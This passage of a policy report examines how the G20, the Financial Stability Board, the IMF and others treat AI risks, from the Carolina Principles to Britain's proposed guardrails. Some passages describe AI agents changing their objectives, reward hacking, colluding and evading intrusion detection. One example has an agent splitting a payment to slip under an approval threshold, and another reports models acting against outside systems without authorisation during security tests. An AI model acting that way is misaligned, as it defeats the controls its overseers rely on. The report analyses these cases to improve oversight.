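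The ministers' second text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), contains 24 principles on research, commercialisation and adoption, none of which names AI. Kratsios explained the thinking in TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*, arguing that policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem". Ten years after Hangzhou, treating AI as one new technology among many had become deliberate policy.

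Three of the principles make up most of the American case: governments should apply the rules they already have for each sector, limit new regulation to "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address", and consider what is lost by adopting a technology late or not at all.

The last point is serious. If a diagnostic program would save 1,000 lives a year and a regulator takes an extra year to approve it, 1,000 people die who might have lived, and nobody investigates their deaths. Regulators tend to overlook such harm. But a government must estimate both the harm from delay and the risk of haste to weigh one against the other, and the ministers proposed no way to estimate the risk.

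The principle on novel considerations leaves more room for safety rules than its sponsors may have intended. Suppose a bank, a hospital and an AI laboratory all run agents built on the same model. A financial supervisor can examine the bank's agent, and a health regulator can examine the hospital's. In most countries no sectoral regulator is responsible for the laboratory's agent, although it may have been given more freedom. A government that wanted to regulate the laboratory could cite the Carolina Principles, because existing law has a gap there.

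*TechRepublic*'s headline therefore slightly overstates what the ministers agreed. They created no new regulator and preferred existing ones, as Washington wanted, but they did not rule out creating one later. They called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" over new technologies while "allowing for engagement in international discussions". Both the American and British governments could accept the second phrase.

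A third text, the AI Prosperity Objectives (G20, 2026), deals with workers. In it, ministers set out nine aims, including apprenticeships, AI lessons for students, retraining and earlier routes into technical jobs. Companies, universities and research institutes can support the aims voluntarily through an "AI Prosperity Compact". One aim is to share information, but about skills and AI adoption, not accidents. Nearly all of the text would fit the World Economic Forum's framing of AI in 2016.

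### Asheville: AI as a source of growth

Finance ministers and central bank governors had met in Asheville, in the same state, on 31 August and 1 September. In their chair's statement, the G20 (2026) called AI a "general-purpose technology" that could profoundly affect the world economy, and predicted that economies that embrace it responsibly would probably set the pace of growth.

They were more specific about risks than the innovation ministers, mentioning risks to the financial sector and other particular sectors, and fraudsters who exploit AI. They also looked forward to a paper from the Financial Stability Board on how financial firms can adopt AI responsibly. The board's chair had just warned them in a letter about frontier models and cyberattacks (Financial Stability Board, 2026). Where their own statement refers to cyber security, however, they welcomed AI as a way to strengthen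 defences.

Central bankers also promised to distinguish "gains in productive capacity from changes in demand". If AI lets factories and offices produce more, an economy can grow faster without higher inflation. If companies are merely spending heavily on data centres, the same growth may push prices up, and a central bank may need to raise interest rates. Central bankers should ask questions like this about AI, but they have no particular expertise in whether an AI agent will accept an order to stop.

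AI was a small part of the meeting. Kirton (2026), in *Promising Progress from the G20 Finance Ministerial Meeting at Asheville*, counted 41 commitments in the statement and found one on AI, one related to it and one further reference. He concluded that the finance ministers had largely left AI to their colleagues in Chapel Hill. Neither group of ministers discussed human control of AI.

### Canada and China

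Before Chapel Hill, Canada had signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public trust and safety, according to Stan. The word "trustworthy" and the occasional "human-centric" may partly reflect such efforts, though the published text doesn't show who asked for what. Lutnick announced afterwards that "we had all 20 countries agree", as quoted in IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). If so, Canada accepted a text with almost nothing in it about safety. (The boast is loose in any case. The Americans had not invited South Africa to Asheville, and the Chapel Hill statement speaks only for the ministers "who assembled" there.)

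Later that month, more than 20 countries, including Canada, Germany and Ireland, joined a Norwegian and Finnish call for international control of AI, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*. A government can take one position in a consensus negotiation and promote a stronger one elsewhere, so the G20's texts are a poor guide to what individual members want.

China's embassy would not confirm beforehand that China would come to Chapel Hill, but Lutnick's count includes it. In Asheville, China rejected four of the 17 paragraphs. Adnkronos' *G20 Finance Heads Urge End to Imbalance-Fueling Nonmarket Policies* (2026) explained that China's objections on trade imbalances, supply chains, shipping lanes and the debts of poorer countries were enough to prevent a joint statement, which in principle needs everyone's support. None of the disputed paragraphs mentions AI. Washington and Beijing had no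 visible disagreement over treating AI as a source of growth with some financial risks.

G20 members may disagree more about who should govern AI. In Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a collection of leaders' essays for the December summit, Xi Jinping's essay is titled "We need just, equitable artificial intelligence governance". Its emphasis on equity is closer to the Brazilian and South African texts than to the American ones. The collection also describes one of the summit's themes as support for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI.

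### Britain's proposal

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, first presented his plan internationally at the United Nations in September 2026. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. A few hours earlier, Donald Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

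On 30 November Prime Minister Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI would top the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. The aim is to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes four "guardrails", which no other G20 government had adopted by early December.

| Proposed guardrail | What governments already had | What would be new |
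|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can notice when it goes wrong and step in | "Human oversight" in the New Delhi and Rio declarations; the OECD's 2024 paragraph on override and decommissioning | An explicit commitment to control by the whole G20, including China |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Yearly voluntary reports under the Hiroshima process | Speed, and a chance to include Chinese developers |
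| Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks | No outside check on the Hiroshima reports | A check on whether the answers are true |
| AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it | The OECD's principle on benefiting people; the G7's list of misuse risks | Very little |

The first guardrail covers both misalignment and loss of control in ordinary language, more directly than any G20 text from Hangzhou to Chapel Hill had. The third would probably be the hardest to negotiate, because independent experts can't check much without access to a company's models and staff. The fourth is so broad that any government could claim to meet it already.

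Burnham's main reason for urgency was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. He said this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He relied on a briefing letter from the government's AI Security Institute.

Part of the difficulty is timing. Suppose outside experts need three months to test a model properly. If a company produces a new model every six months, they finish three months before the next one arrives. If AI does most of the research and the company produces a new model every month, three newer models will exist by the time the experts finish testing the first. People could then still have a working off switch but not know when to use it.

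Burnham also had an immediate political reason to speak. A cyberattack had disrupted Britain's welfare department the week before, and he told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools. The first guardrail would do little to prevent people from misusing AI in this way. Mentioning the attack alongside self-improving systems made the subject feel urgent, but the two problems need different remedies.

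Few details are available so far. Burnham's office said the AI Security Institute would publish proposals for international standards before the Miami summit. Britain's first task as chair will be to win agreement on such technical standards, according to the Politico analysis summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). A useful standard might specify how to test whether a model accepts being shut down, including how many trials to run, what tools to give the model and what result counts as a failure. Institutes in different countries could then compare their findings.

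The British government has not settled its own policy either. Breese (2026) reported in October that ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address (*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Burnham wants international agreement to come before a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order avoids a British law that clashes with what the G20 decides, but it means asking other countries to accept checks Britain has not yet imposed at home. It also lets any reluctant G20 member delay British legislation by delaying the compact.

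### Would new bodies slow AI down, or make it controllable?

The American argument is that new oversight bodies would slow innovation and duplicate the work of regulators who know their own sectors. Huang told the Chapel Hill meeting to "regulate practical and actual harm, and not regulate theoretical and hypothetical harm". Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Musk predicted that AI could enlarge the world economy by 20 to 30 percent, so on this view even a short delay is expensive. Lutnick claimed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) that the ministers' text would give entrepreneurs the confidence to invest.

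Huang's rule is sensible for harms that people can see and repair. If an airline's booking agent overcharges customers, a regulator can order refunds and write a rule for next time. Much of what Stix and colleagues call "deviation" is repairable in this way. The rule fails for "strict" loss of control, which is permanent by definition, because the harm stays hypothetical until it is too late to regulate. Whether one accepts the rule for frontier AI therefore depends on how likely one thinks permanent loss of control is, which the Chapel Hill texts don't discuss.

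Britain argues that no country can secure human control alone. Companies can develop a model in one country and sell it in a hundred, and a government that slows its own companies may hand the lead to another country's. American officials see this competition as a reason to oppose limits, because they worry that American firms would lose their lead over Chinese ones. But if the United States and China accepted the same limits, neither would have to fall behind, so fear of a rival can also be a reason for an agreement.

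The Manchester Compact only works if Washington and Beijing can each check that the other is complying. Weapons inspectors can count missiles, but a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre. A government that kept its promise while its rival secretly broke it would be worse off than with no agreement. The difficulty of verification seems a stronger objection than the complaint about bureaucracy. The guardrail on independent experts is a partial answer, if both governments would let them in.

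The British and American governments are closer on institutions than they sound. Burnham has offered to share the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute with other countries, but has not asked for a new international regulator. The United States has an equivalent, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, with a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's. Governments could agree on common tests and leave national institutes to run them, which would respect the American request for no new bodies. The main dispute is over whether developers should face outside checks at all.

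### What Miami and Manchester could produce

The Miami summit is due on 14 and 15 December 2026, so leaders had not adopted a declaration at the time of writing, on 5 December. Marat Berdyev, the Russian foreign ministry's ambassador for the G20, said the draft was at an advanced stage but members still disagreed over some parts, especially trade, according to RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026). The agency also relayed press reports that the United States had not invited the heads of the IMF and the World Bank.

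If the leaders follow their ministers, they will probably endorse the Carolina Principles and the training objectives. A regulator might then approve a useful product sooner, and companies might pay for more apprenticeships, but the G20 would still have no agreed language on losing control of AI. Stan pointed out that national governments cite G20 language when they act at home, so a Miami text that emphasised sovereignty and the downsides of delay would also give reluctant members something to quote against Britain a few weeks later.

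If the British plan fully succeeds, leaders will promise in November 2027 to keep people in control of AI, endorse common tests and ask an existing organisation to collect incident reports. The OECD would be an obvious candidate because it already collects the Hiroshima reports, though China is not a member and might object. On the scale from mention to mechanism, this outcome would be an agreed text with the beginnings of a mechanism. Only national governments, most importantly those of the United States and China, could force a company to open its laboratory.

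Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 in 2009 and used it to strengthen financial regulation, according to Enikos. One encouraging part of the precedent is that the summits that year produced the Financial Stability Board, the kind of new body that the United States now asks the G20 not to create. But in 2009 the banks had already failed, every government had seen the damage, and each major economy had a central bank and supervisors ready to carry out the leaders' agreements. Burnham is asking governments to act before a disaster, and most of them have few people who can test a frontier model.

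If the Americans refuse, Britain could publish a chair's statement that records who agreed and who did not, as the Americans did with China at Asheville. It could also gather a smaller group of willing countries, perhaps starting with those that joined the Norwegian and Finnish call. The group could run joint tests and share incident reports. Some American companies might cooperate voluntarily, though their government would have no duty to make them.

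## The IMF, World Bank and financial-stability bodies

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis, looks for weaknesses that could hurt many institutions at once. Its work on AI shows that an organisation with an economic mandate doesn't have to leave out severe risks. In June 2026 the FSB published draft guidance on AI agents that might change their own objectives and act before anyone can stop them. But the draft is about agents inside financial firms, and when the board's chair warned G20 ministers about frontier AI that August, he was mainly worried about cyberattacks.

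### How AI could spread a financial crisis

The FSB's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* (2017) drew on workshops in San Francisco and Basel with financial institutions, AI firms and large technology companies. Firms were already using machine learning to assess borrowers, price insurance and look for profitable trades, but there was hardly any data on how widely. The paper described this work as "horizon-scanning" and argued that regulators should consider the consequences before they arrived.

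Stuart Russell had given the World Economic Forum much the same advice about AI in general. The FSB, however, kept returning to the subject, updating its assessment in 2024, giving the G20 a report on monitoring AI adoption in October 2025, and writing guidance for firms in 2026. *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2025) introduced the 2025 reports that October.

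In the 2024 update, the FSB picked out four weaknesses that AI could make worse:

- **Dependence on a few suppliers.** Many banks may rent the same model, or run different models on one company's cloud. If that company goes offline, they all lose the service together.
- **Market correlations.** Firms that use similar models and data may buy and sell the same things at the same time.
- **Cyberattack.** AI can help criminals find flaws in software, write malicious code or impersonate a manager who approves payments.
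- **Model risk, data quality and governance.** A firm may not understand why its model makes a decision, or may not notice that the model has stopped working well.

Much of this was already in the 2017 report. The FSB warned that finance might come to depend on a few large technology firms. If one failed, it could damage the whole system, yet financial regulators might have no authority over these firms. The FSB also noted that many models had been trained on data from years of calm markets and might make bad decisions in a crisis. Cybersecurity was only one item in a list of things to check.

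### Many firms selling at once

Market correlation is the least intuitive of the four, because it can cause a crash even if every model works as its designers intended. Suppose that 20 funds together hold $100 billion of the same company bonds. Each fund's trading model sells a tenth of its bonds whenever the price drops by 2 percent or more, and every $2 billion of sales pushes the price down by 1 percent. Then some bad news lowers the price by 2 percent:

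1. All 20 models sell a tenth of their bonds, nearly $10 billion in total, and the price falls by about another 5 percent.
2. That drop triggers the same rule. The models sell a little over $8 billion more, and the price falls by about another 4 percent.
3. The price is now nearly 11 percent below where it started, and the models are about to sell again.

If only two of the 20 funds had used this rule, they would have sold about $1 billion of bonds. The price would have fallen by another half a percent, too little to start a second round of selling.

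Every model in this example follows its instructions, and every manager can switch off their own model. But a manager who does so still owns bonds that are losing value because of other managers' models. Testing each model separately would not reveal this danger. A supervisor would need to know how many firms use similar models and what would happen if they all acted at once.

AI won't necessarily make markets less stable. The 2017 team thought that faster analysis could correct mistaken prices sooner and even reduce crowded trades, though only "under benign assumptions". The effect depends largely on whether firms use many different models or the same few. By 2026 the FSB was describing the supply of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which firms build their own products, as often highly concentrated. This concentration makes it more likely that firms will rely on the same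 few models and that markets will become less stable.

### The warning of August 2026

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the FSB. His letter to the G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, dated 28 August 2026, came out on 31 August, the day they began meeting in Asheville. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* said the letter's focus on AI departed from his previous two letters. In April, he had asked ministers to watch government bonds, asset prices and private credit.

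The FSB's press release on its August warning (2026) describes frontier models as increasingly autonomous and good at solving problems, with "threat capabilities" as well, and calls their potential impact on cyber risk "the most immediate concern". In context, this seems to rank cyberattacks first among the dangers of frontier AI, not above other financial threats such as a collapse in the bond market. Stan reported the broader claim that AI-driven cyber risk is the most immediate threat to financial stability. That reading is understandable, because the summary on the FSB's *Financial Innovation* page calls it the most immediate concern "to the financial system".

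In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) argued that frontier AI could change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across the whole financial system. Banks' reliance on a few technology suppliers adds to this risk because one successful attack could disrupt many banks. He wanted firms to prepare for faster patching and to be able to rebuild their systems from "bare metal", meaning from empty machines after an attacker has wiped everything.

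The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* compared this with a worst case in Britain's National Risk Register, the government's list of possible emergencies. In that scenario, attackers overwrite the data on financial firms' hard drives, and restoring the systems could take years. People who no longer trust their account balances might then start a bank run.

According to The Record, Bailey also warned that many countries lacked safeguards on how companies develop, release and deploy advanced models. *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (Vasques, 2026) quotes him as saying that supporting "safe and responsible model release and deployment on a global basis" should be a priority, a request well outside banking. He reasoned that "AI will not respect national borders", so a country with weak defences could become a problem for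 everyone else.

This is probably the strongest request about frontier AI that a financial-stability official has made to the G20, and it covers the conduct of AI developers as well as the banks that buy from them. But the FSB promised only to consider what it could do "within its mandate and expertise", which don't extend to AI laboratories. Stan thought the timing was awkward for Washington because the warning came from the sort of multilateral body that the United States wanted to leave out of AI governance.

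The letter also describes an ordinary financial risk, which the FSB would have reason to watch even if every AI model were perfectly safe. Investors had borrowed heavily to buy shares, many of them at prices that reflected optimism about AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), Bailey was also concerned that AI companies and cloud providers were investing in one another. If a cloud company owns part of an AI company that is also one of its biggest customers, trouble at the AI company reduces both the cloud company's sales and the value of its investment.

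### What prompted the warning

Much of the letter's argument came from the Bank of England. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and Bailey said he saw major cybersecurity risks in it (Insurance Journal, 2026). In May the Bank, the British finance ministry and the Financial Conduct Authority said in a joint statement that current frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve in cyber operations, and worked faster and more cheaply. Bailey had also used the phrase about speed, scale and economics before he wrote to the G20, in a letter to an MP, the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*.

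On 27 August more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, gave a similar warning in an open letter, arguing that "status quo security won't be enough", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

In the joint statement, the British authorities described the danger as models being "used maliciously". That covers a criminal who directs a model to break into a bank, but not the incidents that The Record gave as background to Bailey's letter. During security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute, advanced models acted against other organisations' systems in ways the testers had not authorised. These incidents were failures of control as well as of security. The Record did not show that they prompted the letter.

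An exchange in July shows how easily a discussion about losing control of AI can turn into one about cybersecurity. The *Daily Mail* had published an article by Connor Axiotes under a headline about humanity no longer being in control of AI. In *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, Bailey (2026) agreed that Axiotes was right to draw attention to frontier AI's "potential impact on the risk of cyber attacks". He then, naturally for a central banker, defended his bank's own cyber defences, which Axiotes had called unsophisticated.

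Treating the problem as cyber risk does a lot to protect banks. A bank that patches its software quickly and keeps clean backups is better protected against both criminals' tools and agents that have escaped from a laboratory. But the approach fails to stop an escaped agent. Police can arrest a criminal, and governments can threaten one another with retaliation, but someone has to find an escaped agent and shut it down, and a bank can't do that on other companies' servers.

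### Agents that leave their instructions behind

The FSB addressed control most directly two months before the letter, in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). This consultation draft of 10 June sets out 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms. It covers misuse, such as a criminal passing an identity check with an AI-generated video, and malfunction, such as an agent misreading an unclear instruction. It also has a section on what agents might do on their own.

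The FSB warned that AI agents can "dynamically set or modify their objectives" as they learn from their surroundings. They might then take illegal or unauthorised actions that are difficult or impossible for people to override. An agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. It might collude with other agents or find new ways to evade intrusion-detection tools. As firms use more agents, people can't watch them all in real time, so an agent may depart from the firm's intentions without staff "being aware or able to intervene in a timely manner".

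The FSB described a loss of control, in which an AI system acts and people can't correct it in time, but presented it as a problem of risk management. It named "goal misalignment" and reward hacking as causes. The OECD's ten priority risks of 2024 included misalignment but not loss of control, so the FSB went further in this respect.

The draft is also much more practical than the paragraph on override and decommissioning that governments added to the OECD Recommendation. The measures that the FSB suggested include:

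- giving each agent its own identifier and the fewest permissions it needs
- listing prohibited actions, and others that need a person's approval
- requiring two people to authorise large payments
- trying to push an agent outside its limits before and after release
- recording the agent's important intermediate steps, including the data and tools it uses
- installing a "kill switch", which can stop a system completely or hand its work back to people in stages

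Suppose a bank requires approval for any payment above $10,000, and an agent has to pay a supplier $50,000 by the end of the day. The agent splits the bill into six payments of about $8,300, none of which needs approval. It has met its deadline and technically kept to the limit, but defeated the purpose of the rule. A reviewer who saw only that the supplier had received the right amount would be satisfied. A record of the intermediate steps would show what the agent had done, and the bank could then apply the limit to the total paid to each supplier.

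The FSB also asked firms to check on the employees who review AI recommendations. If an employee approves every recommendation without changes, the firm should find out whether the employee is reading them. This is a sensible addition to the approval checkpoints that the OECD's 25 organisations described. Another suggestion, using AI to monitor AI, makes it easier to oversee many agents but adds a second system that somebody has to trust.

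The measures are voluntary. The FSB called them a "menu" and stressed that it did not intend to create an international standard. They also apply only to financial firms, which usually have not trained the models behind their agents. The FSB's example of a test scenario, taken from a British library of scenarios for financial firms, is more conventional than its list of risks. In it, a criminal uses AI agents to get past a firm's controls and create fake staff accounts. A firm could prepare well for that attack without ever rehearsing what to do if its own agent failed to stop.

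The FSB finalised the 12 practices in October 2026. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) lists them among the reports that the board delivered at the request of the American G20 presidency, and adds that the board expects the safe adoption of AI to remain an important part of its work in 2027. The United States had opposed new bodies for governing AI, but was apparently willing to ask an existing one for advice on how to adopt it.

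The practices come close to an agreed text on the scale from mention to mechanism, since the FSB's members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators. They could also lead to a mechanism more easily than most other economic bodies' texts on AI. If a national supervisor chose to adopt the practice on human oversight, its inspectors could visit a bank, ask to see the kill switch and watch someone use it.

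### Why growth economists and supervisors see different risks

The IMF, the World Bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) all belong to the FSB, so they have had the same chance to hear about these risks. The BIS is the closest to the supervisors' work and hosts the FSB's staff. In its 2026 draft, the FSB cited work on AI by the committee of bank supervisors that meets at the BIS and by the BIS's Financial Stability Institute.

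The IMF and the World Bank have approached AI largely through jobs, growth and development. Even when Barhoumi and colleagues considered existential risk in their 2026 work for the IMF, they asked how fear of a catastrophe might affect a government's borrowing costs. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), by contrast, was examining how a bank could stop its AI agent.

| | IMF | World Bank | Financial supervisors |
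|---|---|---|---|
| Usual question | Will the economy grow, and can the government pay its debts? | How can a poorer country raise living standards? | What could make many firms fail together? |
| Usual data | National accounts, budgets, employment | Household surveys, project results | Firms' confidential reports, inspections, stress tests |
| Main power | Conditions on loans | Conditions on projects | Legal authority over banks, insurers and markets |

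Mandates explain much of the difference. An IMF economist advising a finance minister needs a reasonable forecast of growth and tax revenue, and a small chance of disaster barely changes that forecast. Financial supervisors are supposed to care about that small chance, so banks have to show that they could survive "severe but plausible" events. These exercises are considered worthwhile even if the events never happen. This habit makes it easier for supervisors to take an unfamiliar AI risk seriously before there is much evidence of harm.

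The data and powers each institution has reinforce the habit. A supervisor can require a bank to explain an incident that never became public, and can then order changes. The IMF can publish an excellent paper on AI agents, but nobody is obliged to answer its questions about them. Its staff work with government statistics, which cover employment and investment but not how often agents exceed their instructions.

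But the boundary between the two kinds of work isn't fixed. The IMF regularly assesses its members' financial systems, jointly with the World Bank in developing countries. Its staff could use these assessments to ask whether large banks can stop their AI agents and keep operating without them. They could also raise frontier AI in their regular reviews of the American and Chinese economies. Governments might resent questions about their AI companies, and IMF economists aren't qualified to test models, but they wouldn't need much technical knowledge to ask who does.

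The World Bank also has a practical reason to take an interest. Bailey warned that differences between countries in cyber defences and the ability to recover "may themselves become a source of vulnerability". A poorer country gains a lot by moving welfare payments onto a digital system, but if an attack or a faulty agent stops the system, families may go without food. When the Bank pays for such a system, it could also pay for backups and a manual way to make payments. This would be ordinary development work, and it would help whether a criminal, a software error or an AI agent that nobody could control caused the failure.

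Supervisors can do less about the frontier models themselves. If most large banks came to depend on one developer's model, their supervisors would have good reason to examine that developer, but their focus would be the service it sells to banks. A more capable model that the developer used only for its own research could be much more dangerous, and bank supervisors would have no reason to ask about it.

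## Other risks left out, and why

Besides neglecting loss of control, the economic bodies did little about four other dangers: malicious use (cyberattacks and biological weapons), military use, the concentration of power in a few companies or governments, and harm to workers' rights and bargaining power.

The table gives the year each institution first reached each of four steps: mention, workstream, agreed text and mechanism. An agreed text also counts as a mention, so if an institution's first mention was in an agreed text, the table lists only the agreed text.

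| Institution | Loss of control | Malicious use | Military use | Concentration of power | Workers' rights and bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Mention 2015, workstream 2023 | Mention 2015 | Mention 2015 | Mention 2024 | Mention 2017 |
| OECD | Mention and workstream 2022, text 2024 | Text 2019, workstream 2022 | Mention 2022 | Mention 2022, workstream 2023 | Text 2019, workstream 2023 |
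| G7 | Text 2023, mechanism 2026 | Text 2023, mechanism 2025 | Text 2024 | Text 2024 | Text 2024 |
| G20 | Text 2023 | Text 2019 | | | Text 2019 |
| IMF | Mention 2026 | | | | |
| World Bank | | | | | |
| Financial Stability Board | Mention and text 2026 | Mention 2017, workstream 2024, text 2026 | | Mention 2017, workstream 2024 | |

Some of these entries give the institutions generous credit. The G20's text on loss of control is only the phrase "human oversight", and the G7's is about models that copy themselves. The two mechanisms are the Hiroshima reports, which nobody verifies, and the questions about agents that the OECD added to them in 2026. The IMF's mention is about existential risk and interest rates. An empty cell means that no example has been found, though one may exist.

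### Autonomous weapons

In 2017 the World Economic Forum published a box on autonomous weapons by Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, in the same chapter as Stuart Russell's box on misalignment. Rickli used the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten one of the world's best Go players the year before. Some of its moves puzzled observers because its designers had built it to maximise the chance of winning, whatever the margin. Rickli argued that a weapon with the same design would score a victory that killed one enemy and a victory that killed 1,000 equally, and would therefore break the principle in the laws of war that force must be proportionate.

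Rickli also worried that autonomous weapons would make relations between states less stable. Rickli argued that strong defences had discouraged attacks since 1945. But autonomous weapons favour swarming, in which many strike together and overwhelm a defence, and a government that expects its defences to fail has a reason to attack first. Rickli thought that an arms race was very likely and that it would be too late to go back once armies had deployed the first fully autonomous weapons.

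The warning was very urgent, but the Forum did not follow it with a programme. The chapter's conclusion doesn't mention weapons. Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister, sat on the report's advisory board, so the Forum had access to someone with the power to act. The Forum returned to AI in war in its 2024 and 2026 reports, but only to write about it.

The OECD did much the same. The list of dangerous developments from its October 2022 workshop began with weapons, but none of its ten priority risks of 2024 concerns military use.

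Mandates explain much of this. In their 2023 New Delhi declaration, reproduced by The Quint, G20 leaders called their group "not the platform to resolve geopolitical and security issues". Governments had also been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, so a finance ministry had little reason to open a second negotiation. But G20 leaders apply their rule loosely. In Johannesburg, the G20 (2025) called for peace in Sudan, the Democratic Republic of Congo, the Occupied Palestinian Territory and Ukraine, then listed about a dozen issues that AI raises without including weapons.

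The G7, which does discuss security, went further. In May 2024, *G7-led Principles for Military AI Governance* (Jagtiani and Sabatino, 2024) argued that the group should take the lead. The next month, G7 leaders recognised "the need for a framework for responsible development and use" of military AI and encouraged more states to endorse an existing political declaration. The leaders agreed on this text, but it required nothing new of the G7's own armed forces. Government objections probably matter more than mandates, since the UN talks had the right mandate and had still produced no agreement when Rickli wrote.

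### Hackers and biological weapons

Malicious use entered the agreed texts early because it looks like an ordinary product-safety problem. The OECD's 2019 safety principle already covers "foreseeable use or misuse" (quoted in Wyckoff 2023), and the G20 adopted its own version of the OECD principles a month later. The principles committed governments to very little. The G7's 2023 list was the first to include cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

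The institutions have since treated cyberattacks and biological weapons very differently. In 2017 the Forum's staff thought online security would depend on whether AI learned to attack better than it learned to defend. By August 2026 the chair of the Financial Stability Board was warning G20 ministers about attacks that use frontier models. According to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026), the finance ministers called for stronger measures against financial crime that uses technology.

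Biological misuse hardly appears outside the G7's list, although the danger is easy to describe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who used an AI system built to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent. Similar methods might produce pathogens that spread more easily and resist treatment, and a language model could explain the steps to people without expert training.

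The G7 itself lost interest. Its leaders' 2024 communiqué mentions biotechnology's "convergence with AI" only in a promise to promote responsible innovation. In June 2025 they issued a statement on AI for prosperity, which appears in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* pointed out that advanced models might speed up the development of such weapons, and that leading scientists were also warning about loss of control.

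Measurement is probably the best explanation for the difference. Banks can count attacks and add up their losses, so economists can estimate what better defences are worth. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks. The nearest substitute is a test of how much a model would help a novice attacker, but finance ministries lack the staff to run such tests and have little reason to commission them.

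### Power in a few hands

Unions identified the concentration of power as a risk three years before it came up at the OECD's workshop. When governments adopted the AI Principles in 2019, the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) warned that a few companies were capturing most of the AI market. In *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence calls for a “fair transition”*, TUAC asked governments to make sure that companies shared productivity gains.

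The only agreed text so far is a sentence in the G7's 2024 communiqué, in which leaders encouraged competition authorities to monitor the AI industry and prevent adverse effects early. The Financial Stability Board has studied banks' dependence on a few suppliers, but it did so to protect banks.

A lack of measures can't explain much of this omission. One standard index of market concentration adds up the squares of each firm's percentage share. Four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent score 2,600, while 20 equal firms score 500. But the index covers only part of the problem. Experts at the 2022 workshop worried about unaccountable companies and about governments that use AI for profiling and censorship. A company's market share doesn't show whether a ministry could still refuse its terms, and no competition authority investigates a government's censorship.

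Objections by members seem a better explanation. Governments want the leading AI companies at home, and none is likely to sign a text that describes its own use of AI as repression. The OECD's guidance on how companies should identify and deal with AI's harms is consistent with this. The OECD published it on 19 February 2026 (Petterson, 2026, *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*). OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* criticised the guidance for not listing anti-competitive harms and for overlooking governments as users, and potential abusers, of AI. But the OECD wrote the guidance for companies, which may be the only reason it left governments out.

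### Skills instead of bargaining power

The economic bodies wrote more about workers than about any other group, but mostly about workers' skills. Suppose a warehouse gives its staff sensors that time every movement. A training course can teach them to use the system, but the law and what they can negotiate determine whether the employer may use it to set their pace, cut their pay or choose whom to dismiss.

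In its 2019 response to the AI Principles, TUAC welcomed the references to a "fair transition" and social dialogue, then listed issues that still needed attention. These included algorithms that set prices, and therefore wages, on online platforms; monitoring through sensors and "smart gloves"; bias in personnel decisions; and machines that harm workers' physical or mental health.

The OECD did listen to unions, up to a point. For its 2023 *Employment Outlook* it surveyed 14 large union confederations, and over a third of them said that AI might weaken collective action and social dialogue, according to Statista. At an OECD consultation in April 2024, Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, said that workers would not see AI's benefits "unless they are at the bargaining table" (UNI Global Union, 2024). That June, G7 leaders asked their labour ministers for an action plan on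 AI at work, covering workers' rights as well as retraining.

The OECD's 2026 guidance therefore disappointed unions. TUAC's *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* objected that the guidance omits collective bargaining and the dangers AI poses in the workplace. The guidance recommends informing and consulting the people affected, but gives them no part in monitoring risks or deciding how to address them. The OECD, however, says the guidance covers every risk area in the international standards behind it, including labour standards and human rights.

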